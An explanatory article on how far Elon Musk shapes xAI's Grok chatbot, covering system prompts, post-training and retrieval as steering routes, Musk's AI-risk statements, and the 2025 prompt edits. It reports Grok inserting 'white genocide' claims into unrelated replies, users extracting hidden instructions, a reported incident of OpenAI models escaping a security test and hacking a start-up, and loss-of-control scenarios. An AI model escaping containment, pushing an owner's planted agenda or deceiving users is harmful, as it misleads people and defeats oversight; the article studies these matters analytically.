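# Grok, Elon Musk and AI risk: what the chatbot says and how far its owner shapes it

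## Who controls Grok and how a chatbot's opinions can be changed

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It runs on a series of large language models, also called Grok. Such models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. xAI first released the chatbot in November 2023 to paying users of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought the year before. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he has publicly ordered changes to Grok's answers on political questions. How far he shapes those answers depends partly on who can give orders at xAI and partly on the technical method used, because a company can change what its chatbot tells people in several quite different ways.

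### Ownership

Musk's company xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a sale of shares to the public, lists Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Most of his votes come from a class of shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of all votes after the sale, enough to decide any matter that goes to the shareholders, including who sits on the board.

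Votes determine who can overrule whom, but they aren't evidence that Musk ordered a particular answer, because employees write the chatbot's instructions and train it.

xAI, the company that develops Grok, took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Three months later Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. All three names refer to the same company, and researchers mostly still use xAI. A merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, would have changed the corporate structure again, but the two sides ended talks in December 2026 because they could not agree on a valuation, as Betz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*.

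### Where people meet Grok

X users can tag Grok's account under a post, and Grok replies publicly. They can also press a button to have Grok explain or analyse a post. On Grok's app and website, people talk to it in private, as they would with ChatGPT. X users have not needed a subscription to use Grok since December 2024, though those who pay can ask more questions, according to *xAI*, a research report for investors (Zou, 2026). SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features as of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier.

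Programmers can also use the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive its replies. The API may run without the instructions that xAI gives the public chatbot. Researchers like it because a script can send a model thousands of questions in an afternoon.

These differences affect what anyone can conclude from a Grok answer. Other people, including journalists, soon see a strange public reply on X, but the person who asked may be the only one to see a strange reply in the app. API results describe the model, which is not quite the same as the product most people use.

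The version of Grok also matters, because xAI replaces its models every few months. Grok 4.7, for example, dates from September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). An answer under the Grok name may also come from a model that xAI did not train. In October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot, a platform for handing complex tasks to AI, would be able to call on other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Rakt, 2026, *Grok Bot*).

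### The system prompt

The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to change its system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. The model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and whatever follows as one long document, and it writes its reply as a continuation of that document. An instruction such as "keep answers short" or "do not trust newspapers" therefore affects every reply without changing the model itself, and it stops having an effect once the company deletes it.

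Companies train their models to give these instructions priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a ranking that puts the system prompt first, then the user's messages, and web search results last. If the company's instructions conflict with the user's, the model is supposed to follow the company's.

A company can edit a chatbot's prompt with little effort, because the new text takes effect without retraining or a new release. Neumann and colleagues cite Anthropic, which at first permitted some sexual or violent creative writing in the prompt for its chatbot Claude, then within months changed the prompt to prohibit graphic versions of it. xAI revised the prompt for Grok's replies on X several times in a single week of July 2025.

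Most AI companies keep their system prompts secret and instruct the model not to reveal them, so outsiders have to extract the text with trick questions and cannot be sure it is complete. xAI's July 2025 edits are known in detail because the company had published its prompts on a public code-hosting site, which dates each change and shows the lines added or removed. This is about the best evidence available, but readers still have to trust that the live chatbot uses the published text. The file also doesn't show how much a given line affects the chatbot's answers, and Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report any systematic test of what their system prompts do.

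### Post-training

In its first and longest round of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text in almost any voice, including many that a company would not want in a product. In post-training, the company turns this model into an assistant with a consistent manner and fairly consistent opinions. Staff write guidelines for good answers. The model produces several answers to a question, and people or other models score them against the guidelines. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the preferences set out in the guidelines become part of the model.

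An owner can change the model's opinions by having the guidelines rewritten, choosing other graders or supplying other sample answers. This takes weeks rather than minutes and costs far more than adding a sentence to a prompt, but the change is harder to find and undo. It also applies everywhere the model is used, including the app, the X account and the API.

Outsiders can see almost none of this. They can see that a new version answers some questions differently, but the guidelines, the graders and their scores stay inside the company, as do the other changes made between versions. Researchers can learn more from open models, which anyone may download, if the developer has also released a copy from before post-training, because they can then put the same questions to both copies. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) concludes that geopolitical bias in language models originates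 in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. So opinions can enter at this stage, but the finding doesn't show whether anyone intended this, because graders who reward what sounds sensible to them could also tilt a model.

The choice of documents for the first round of training can also slant a model's opinions. This is a clumsy way for an owner to address a particular complaint, because it requires training a model from the beginning.

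### Retrieval

Grok can supplement what it learned in training by searching the web and X while it composes a reply, a process called retrieval. The model decides when to search and writes the search terms itself. A search tool returns a ranked set of pages and posts and adds their text to the document the model is continuing, and the reply draws on this text. If the results do not settle the question, the model can search again.

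At each step, an owner can adjust which sites the tool covers, how it ranks what it finds, or the system prompt's instructions on which sources to prefer or ignore. Grok is unusual because one company runs the model, the search tool and the social network that supplies many of the posts, including Musk's. SpaceX presents this as an advantage, saying that live access to X grounds Grok's answers in current knowledge and "diverse viewpoints". Whether it does depends on who posts on X and whose posts the search ranks first.

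Outsiders can see only part of the retrieval process. Grok often shows links to the sources it used, so a reader can check whether they support the reply, but the reader can't see the pages that the tool ranked too low to matter. Retrieval can also mislead anyone who compares answers over time, because the reply to the same question can change from one day to the next merely because people posted different things.

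### One question by three routes

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's owner thinks rent control is a mistake, and a user asks the chatbot, "Does rent control help tenants?" If the owner doesn't intervene, the chatbot replies that rent controls protect existing tenants but tend to reduce the number of flats to let, and that the answer depends on whose interests one puts first.

The owner could have the line "Be sceptical of price controls" added to the system prompt. Ten minutes later, the chatbot's reply to a question about rent control would begin with the shrinking supply of housing and mention the protected tenants only at the end. A programmer who sent the same question through the API, without the company's prompt, would still get the old reply. If the company publishes its prompts, anyone can find the line and the date it was added.

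Suppose the owner instead has the post-training guidelines changed so that answers emphasising lost supply score higher. The chatbot's answers stay the same for weeks, until a new version is released. That version gives the sceptical reply everywhere, including through the API, and there is no instruction for anyone to find. Its answers to questions that nobody at the company had in mind, such as those about minimum wages, may also have changed.

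The owner can also leave the prompt and model unchanged but have the search tool rank landlords' associations above housing research. The chatbot then cites real sources and quotes them correctly, but its answer still favors landlords. This bias disappears when search is turned off.

Putting the same question to a model with and without the prompt, with and without search, and in successive versions can therefore help a tester locate a change, but not the motive for it. Owner steering means a change in a chatbot's answers that the owner or the owner's staff made in order to change the opinion expressed. Distinguishing it from an accident requires evidence of purpose, such as a public order or an edit whose wording makes the aim clear.

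### The standard xAI set itself

xAI has promised that Grok will not take sides. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, a study of how AI models discuss their own makers, quote the company's aim of a "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" system, and the slogan on Grok's landing page, "The truth-seeking AI assistant." In its prospectus SpaceX defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". Other developers have made comparable commitments. OpenAI's published rules, for example, forbid its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own.

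xAI promises both truth and neutrality, which are not always compatible. On rent control, an assistant pursuing the truth might conclude that one side has the better evidence, and half its users would then call it partisan. Some researchers think neutrality is impossible anyway. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes Tijl De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because any answer has to emphasise some things over others. De Bie is probably right, but the promise still has some force, because people can object to an answer on rent control changing at the owner's wish even if they don't know what a neutral answer would be.

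### Do models take after their makers?

De Bie's view comes from a large comparison of models that he helped run. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the work in January 2026.

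The design is indirect because models often change their answers to a political questionnaire when the wording changes, and few people use chatbots to answer questionnaires. Its weakness is that each model evaluates its own responses.

The clearest differences were between regions of the world. American models, asked in English, were more favourable toward Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models, asked in Chinese, were more favourable toward Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed most. Gemini favoured figures who stood for inclusion, equality and the environment, while Grok was relatively more favourable toward those who stood for national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance.

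The study gives little support for attributing that result to Musk, although Dolan attributes such differences to corporate culture. Buyl and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody supposes Musk shaped, were close to Grok. Gemini may well have been the outlier. The researchers did not try to identify causes because they lacked information about how companies build their models. They also tested Grok 1.5, which xAI had announced in March 2024, almost a year before the first of the prompt changes that made Grok's politics a public issue.

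## What Musk says about AI risk and why he builds AI anyway

Identifying Musk's influence on what Grok tells people about AI requires knowing what Musk believes, and his views have shifted. In 2024 and 2025 he put the chance that AI would end badly at 10 to 20 percent. By the summer of 2026 he still called the risk real but no longer gave a number.

### The estimates

In October 2024 Musk told the Future Investment Initiative, a business conference in Riyadh, that AI was most likely going to be great, but that there was a chance, "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out that xAI was reportedly seeking new money at the time, at a valuation of about $40 billion. Musk also called AI "a significant existential threat" that week, so he may well have had extinction in mind. But his estimate was for AI going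 "bad", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

He was more specific in early 2025. On Joe Rogan's podcast he offered "only a 20% chance of annihilation" as reassurance. On a podcast with Senator Ted Cruz he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. These are extinction-risk estimates, the probabilities people give that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People in the field often call them p(doom).

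In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, from July 2026, editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his 10 to 20 percent estimate and asked whether he had changed his view. He answered that he still saw some risk: "It's not zero." When she asked again whether he stood by 10 to 20 percent, he replied that in the long run we are all dead, and began to talk about the heat death of the universe. Several writers treated the figure as a fresh estimate from Musk, though it was Minton Beddoes who brought it up. The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, in its summary of *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says Musk maintained it, and Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology columnist, also attributes it to him.

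Musk was much more definite about control. He told The Economist that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years. He argued that the gap between AI and people would by then be greater than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and that nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge.

The definition of p(doom) therefore matters a good deal. Some people count a permanent loss of control as doom even if everyone survives. By that definition, Musk's forecast implies odds above 50 percent, although he expects most of those futures to be pleasant. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people want), expects much worse. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if companies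 build superintelligence without better alignment, after which "most people could die".

Musk's old figure is not unusual among people who have worked on AI. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, as putting the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as putting it at over 10 percent within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That outcome is closer to what Musk described in Riyadh than to what he described on the podcasts.

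### The good outcome is likelier

Musk's simplest reason for building AI is that he expects it to go well. He told The Economist that AI and robots would produce more goods and services than people could consume, and that money would stop mattering by 2036. He added that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one. The newspaper's article about the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reports that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that he has decided to look on the bright side. It adds that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests".

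Even if AI will probably turn out well, a small chance of extinction leaves open whether to build it. Axios compares the situation to an aircraft maker's head of safety saying that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets at such odds.

Another option is to wait. If a five-year delay cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 15, people would give up five years of abundance but be five percentage points more likely to be around for all the years after that. Waiting would be the worse choice only if those five years were worth an enormous amount or the delay did very little for safety. Musk could argue for either of these, but saying that the good outcome is more likely doesn't support either one.

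Musk's answer to the rocket question began with "Yes, but" and turned immediately to whether anyone could do anything about the risk. He had said something similar a year earlier, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but if not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". That would be an odd thing to say about a risk he could choose not to take, so whether his attitude is reasonable depends largely on whether he really has no choice.

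### Better to take part than to watch

Musk cites his own history to argue that AI development will accelerate whatever he does. He told The Economist that he stayed out of AI for a long time, and helped to create OpenAI only as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader in the field. His attempt to balance Google thus produced two more fast-moving AI companies. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", and that one can be sad about it or join in.

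In October 2026 Musk made the same case to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a translation of parts of the conversation in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In it, Musk said that AI still threatened human survival, but that no individual could stop a worldwide race. He said he could either watch from outside or take part, and that taking part might give him some practical means of correcting the models' course.

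Musk was blunter with his own staff. In August 2026 he told employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He said this was why SpaceX had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026) replied in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that if nobody will be able to control AI, it hardly matters who builds it first.

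Landymore has a point, but Musk could answer that a builder who loses control of a system may still have decided what it values, much as parents shape children who will one day ignore them. If so, being first could matter a great deal.

That answer also needs two other claims to be true. One is that the values survive as the system becomes far more intelligent than its makers. The other is that xAI would instil better values than whichever company would otherwise win. Musk's own opinions make the second claim hard to defend. He told The Economist that Amodei is "a very principled person" and that nobody he had met at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector". If Anthropic, the current leader, is run by decent people, the case for overtaking it has to rest on xAI knowing something about safety that Anthropic doesn't. xAI's record on safety, which a later section examines, doesn't make that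 easy to believe. Musk also says that the last time he entered AI to improve matters, he sped up the race.

### The argument from truth-seeking

Musk told The Economist that the most important thing for safety is that an AI be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI will foster humanity. For him, the slogan on Grok's landing page is therefore a plan for avoiding the catastrophe as well as advertising.

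Part of the argument concerns lying. Musk told Isaacson that a developer who forces a model to accept two contradictory statements as true will drive it into something like madness. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL satisfies both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

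According to Huxiu's summary, Musk also thinks that an AI deeply curious about the universe would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen and want to preserve it. It would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them.

HAL is a good argument against giving a powerful machine contradictory orders, but it doesn't show that a machine with consistent beliefs is safe. An AI could have a perfectly accurate picture of the world and use it to pursue something terrible for humans, just as a con man uses true beliefs about his victims to cheat them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, training an AI to find out what is true doesn't determine what it will do with that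 knowledge.

Curiosity gives an AI a goal, but not an especially kind one. People find chimpanzees fascinating but have also experimented on them and cut down their forests. An AI that valued humans as specimens would have a reason to keep some of them, but not necessarily all eight billion, or in conditions they would choose.

Musk seems to accept some of this. In the same answer to The Economist, he said that developers should make sure AI has good values, cares about humanity and wants people to be happy and prosper. That is a much better goal than curiosity, but he did not explain how truth-seeking would make an AI care about humanity. He offered the connection as a hunch from his "biological neural net".

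In post-training, somebody has to decide which answers count as true. If the owner overrules the graders whenever he dislikes a conclusion, the model learns to give his conclusions instead. A model trained both to follow the evidence and to reach the conclusions its owner wants would be in the position Musk warns about. His theory of safety therefore gives him a reason to leave Grok's opinions alone, though he has not always done so.

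### What he has supported

Musk has backed limits on AI more often than most people who sell it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. His signature isn't strong evidence of his motives, since he founded xAI the same year and a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter in 2026, Musk described himself as just "one of many" signatories.

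Musk's support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence of his views on AI risk, because it gave him no obvious advantage over his rivals. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, including xAI, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication about the AI industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

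By July 2026 Musk preferred a lighter arrangement, in which the leading labs, including Chinese ones, would hold a call about safety every week or two and give one another a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. Fortune (2026) reported that he did not want the government to review the models, but only to step in if a company refused to deal with a danger that its competitors had found. He argued that officials lack the technical knowledge, while competitors have both the knowledge and a motive to expose one another's failings. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model, whose cybersecurity risks the White House learned about through Amazon. But competitors have an equally good motive to exaggerate a danger in order to delay a rival, or to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment.

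Musk gave that interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and hacked a start-up, according to *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026). The start-up was Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share code and models. In September Amodei cited the incident in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he asked for more time between major advances to test each one properly, not for a halt.

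Within hours of Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right", in a post quoted by The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Musk made no such commitment in the words quoted. A month later he told Isaacson that no one could stop the race. The two statements are compatible, because companies can agree to slow a race that none of them could stop alone, but Musk risked much less by agreeing in a post on X than he did by supporting SB 1047.

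In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

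### Three predictions about Grok

If Grok follows Musk's stated belief, it should rate the risk from AI higher than other chatbots do. This comparison is better evidence of his influence than Grok's number alone, because an answer of 10 to 20 percent might equally come from Musk or Hinton. Both men's figures are common in the text that companies train chatbots on.

According to Huxiu's summary of the October 2026 conversation, Musk now also worries that an AI trained on many stories of machines destroying humanity might absorb their hostility. He wants the industry to supply more hopeful material. If he acted on this, he would want Grok to be more optimistic, so a low estimate of AI risk from a recent version would not rule out his influence.

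If Grok follows xAI's commercial interest, it would probably play down AI risk. Most heads of large technology companies did so in statements The Obsolete Newsletter collected in late 2024. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm to say outright that AI might wipe out humanity. Altman had also said so in 2015, but his tone became more optimistic as OpenAI grew.

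Some critics instead believe that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful. Axios notes that many people read Hubinger's warning this way because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios replies that if fear sold AI, more executives would be spreading it. This seems the better argument, particularly for SpaceX, which now has public shareholders to reassure and a lawsuit to defend.

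If Grok reflects Musk's rivalry with other labs, it should call AI dangerous and xAI the safer builder. His beliefs about AI could also produce alarming answers to general questions, so a tester would have to ask about companies by name to tell the two influences apart. Musk has fought Altman in court over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial company, but in July 2026 he mostly praised Anthropic. If Grok reflects this rivalry, it should therefore be more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

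Grok may of course answer much as other chatbots do, in which case there is nothing for Musk's influence to explain.

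## Two prompt changes in early 2025: Musk's critics and South Africa

Grok criticised Musk for months before the first known edit in his favour. In November 2024 it described him as one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X. In January 2025 users asked it for a yes or no answer on whether Musk was a good person, and it answered no. Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, asked for reasons and got a long list, including working conditions at Tesla, a settlement over securities fraud charges and misinformation about COVID-19. Grok also credited Musk with innovation and ended by calling the question subjective.

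xAI released a new model, Grok 3, on 17 February 2025. Within the week, users were posting screenshots in which it chose Trump or Musk as someone who deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who ran its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Staff stopped it by adding a line to the prompt that barred Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

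Other replies named Musk as the biggest source of misinformation, or listed him with Trump and Vladimir Putin as a threat to the United States. The Decoder noted that the answers were partly random and depended on how the question was worded, and that Grok sometimes defended Musk and Trump. People share the screenshots that surprise them, so these are evidence that users could get such answers from Grok but not that it usually gave them.

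### The February line

On 23 February, X user Wyatt Walls posted a line from Grok's instructions for handling search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Some users had found the instruction by asking "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" with the "Think" setting on, which displays the model's working before its answer. The working mentioned an explicit instruction not to name either man, as TechCrunch reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025). eWeek reports that a user found the line by asking Grok to print all the instructions it followed when answering such a question.

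Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask to see theirs, so a printed list is weak evidence on its own. But Babuschkin confirmed the same day that the line was real.

The line made Grok ignore any page that linked Musk to misinformation and build its answer from the rest, but it didn't tell Grok to speak well of him. A reader who had not turned on the Think setting could have seen a normal answer with real links, but without Musk's and Trump's names. The instruction didn't remove the model's own opinions. Walls got round it, and VentureBeat quotes the reply, a profane message to Musk and Trump about the wild things they post.

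The line was probably in the prompt for a few days at most, since Grok 3 had been naming Musk earlier in the week. TechCrunch reproduced the omission once, but Grok was naming Trump again by the morning of Sunday 23 February, according to AINews' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change*. Two days later, MacRumors (2025) found that Grok was naming both men.

Babuschkin blamed the change on an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. He wrote that the person had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed* also quotes his posts as saying that "Elon was not involved at any point". He thought the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt and had reversed the change as soon as they complained.

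Users found the line quickly, even though the prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions. Babuschkin said this was to stop them from appearing in replies by accident. MacRumors pointed out that Babuschkin had also worked at OpenAI, so a past job there did little to explain the change. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, more usefully asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

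### South Africa

Three months later, Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white people there, especially farmers, are victims of organised killing. Musk is from South Africa and often shares claims of violence and discrimination against its white population. That same week in May 2025, the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans.

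On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X brought up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When someone asked what the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer earned, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and went on to discuss murder rates on farms and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", in a reply quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A baseball podcast asked for the statistics of another player, Gunnar Henderson, and Grok supplied them before turning to attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Grok also raised the subject in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about HBO Max's new name. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that when users complained, Grok would apologise and then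 return to South Africa.

Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were then deleted.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that "an unauthorized modification" had changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but this review "was circumvented", in the words that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes.

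The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, the public code-hosting site, where people could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to hire a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Platformer, whose author's partner works at Anthropic, welcomed the plan to publish the prompts "if the company sticks with it".

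xAI confirmed what kind of edit this was, but not the wording. What people know of the text comes from Grok, which told users, among them the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, that it had orders to treat white genocide as real. If that is right, the model obeyed only in part. Many of its replies called the subject "complex" or "controversial" and stopped short of endorsing the claim, so the edit had more effect on what Grok talked about than on what it concluded.

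The edit may also have unintentionally affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May Grok questioned whether six million Jews were killed and suggested that the figure might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder suspected that the edit was the cause, because the prompt Grok had shown Tufekci reportedly included a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. This is plausible but uncertain, since the off-topic replies had stopped the day before. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both South Africa and the Holocaust.

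### Did an employee act alone?

xAI's explanation in May was vaguer than many reports of it. NDTV wrote that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but that phrase comes from one of Grok's own replies, and xAI's statement mentions only the unauthorized modification. The promise to stop employees from bypassing review does imply that an employee was responsible. xAI did not name the person, however, or explain the motive. Nor did it say what had happened to the personnel involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

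One person could have made either edit. In February, xAI's staff had just used a prompt change to stop the death-penalty answers, so an employee who saw Grok calling Musk a liar might well have made another without being told to. In May, anyone who had tried the new prompt on a few ordinary questions would have noticed the problem, which suggests that nobody did. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the prompt is how someone would change a bot very quickly if they didn't care how else it affected the system.

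Grok's independence on other occasions also counts in xAI's favour. The company had left Grok's criticism of Musk alone for months, and Platformer found many cases in which Grok contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. As late as November 2026, Grok publicly criticised Musk for being friendly on X with a man whom Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, describes as a Nazi. These cases suggest that Musk had not given a standing order to protect him, or that his staff carried it out badly.

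But none of this rules out an instruction from above in either case. Employees also skip tests when their boss is impatient, and the people most able to bypass a review are usually senior. Babuschkin wrote that the employee behind the February change had asked nobody for confirmation, while The Decoder reports that the change wasn't caught in review before a larger update went live. Both can be true, but if there was a review, other people had a chance to stop the edit and didn't.

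One edit removed criticism of Musk, and the other promoted a claim he had often made. Honest mistakes should sometimes go against the owner, so a random slip seems very unlikely, though two cases are not many and users may look harder for edits that favour Musk. The evidence would look the same whether an employee was following his orders or trying to please him. It would also look the same if a saboteur had made the May edit to embarrass the company, since the subject was very well suited to that.

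Even if xAI's account is completely true, the February edit was owner steering, which includes changes made by staff, because its wording names the opinion it was meant to keep out. The May edit almost certainly qualifies too, since xAI itself described it as prescribing a response on a political topic, although a saboteur would have had a different purpose. If a lone employee made each change, Musk did not order them, but xAI would still be at fault for having staff who guessed what he wanted and could change the prompt without anyone stopping them.

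xAI could settle most of this. A company that reviews prompts as it reviews code normally has a record of who made each change and who approved it, and internal messages might show whether anyone had asked for it. Outsiders have seen neither. They have Babuschkin's word that Musk was not involved in February, and Babuschkin worked for Musk. For May they don't have even that, because the statement doesn't mention Musk at all.

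### What the published prompts show

xAI kept its first promise within days. The prompts it posted told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, which found that Anthropic was the only other major company among those it checked to publish such texts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit, still gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta no credit at all for openness about their prompts. It listed xAI's prompts for the Grok bot on X, the button that explains posts, the Grok 3 and Grok 4 chatbots, and a short text that xAI puts in front of requests through the API.

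On this measure xAI was more open than most of its rivals, and researchers could use the prompts it published. *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview, in order to test a method of detecting ideological shifts from a chatbot's answers. The results suggest that the method works on a long, real prompt as well as on short artificial ones. Such a test could detect an edit that a company had not disclosed, but it could not identify who was behind it.

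The published prompt history is reliable only if xAI keeps it up to date. In July 2025, xAI blamed several prompt lines for a series of antisemitic replies. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that one of those lines had never appeared in the published history. He concluded that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to publish every new prompt automatically. He also noticed that Babuschkin's February post about not protecting the prompts had disappeared.

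The updates then seem to have stopped. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until early June 2026, dated the last one to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which tracks the repository's activity, also listed the latest change as six months old and rated the repository inactive. In April 2026 Willison was already calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. The December prompt is weak evidence about a model released the following summer.

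A complete and current record of the prompts would cover only one of the ways to change a chatbot's opinions. It would show instructions about sources, like the February line, but not how search results are ranked or what was done in post-training. Anthropic demonstrated harmlessly how much a company can change a chatbot's behavior without editing its prompt. It found the parts of a Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend ten dollars, that version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

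Grok may also have been changed less visibly between the two episodes. In April 2025 The Decoder again asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now replied that this was hard to determine, even when the journalist rephrased the question. Grok also questioned what counts as misinformation, much as Musk does. xAI said the prompt had not changed.

The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of deliberate modification. One journalist's questions are weak evidence for that, and different search results could also have produced more cautious answers. But a change in two models at once does suggest a shared cause or a decision to adjust both. Nobody outside xAI could check what the company said about the prompt, because it did not start publishing its prompts until May.

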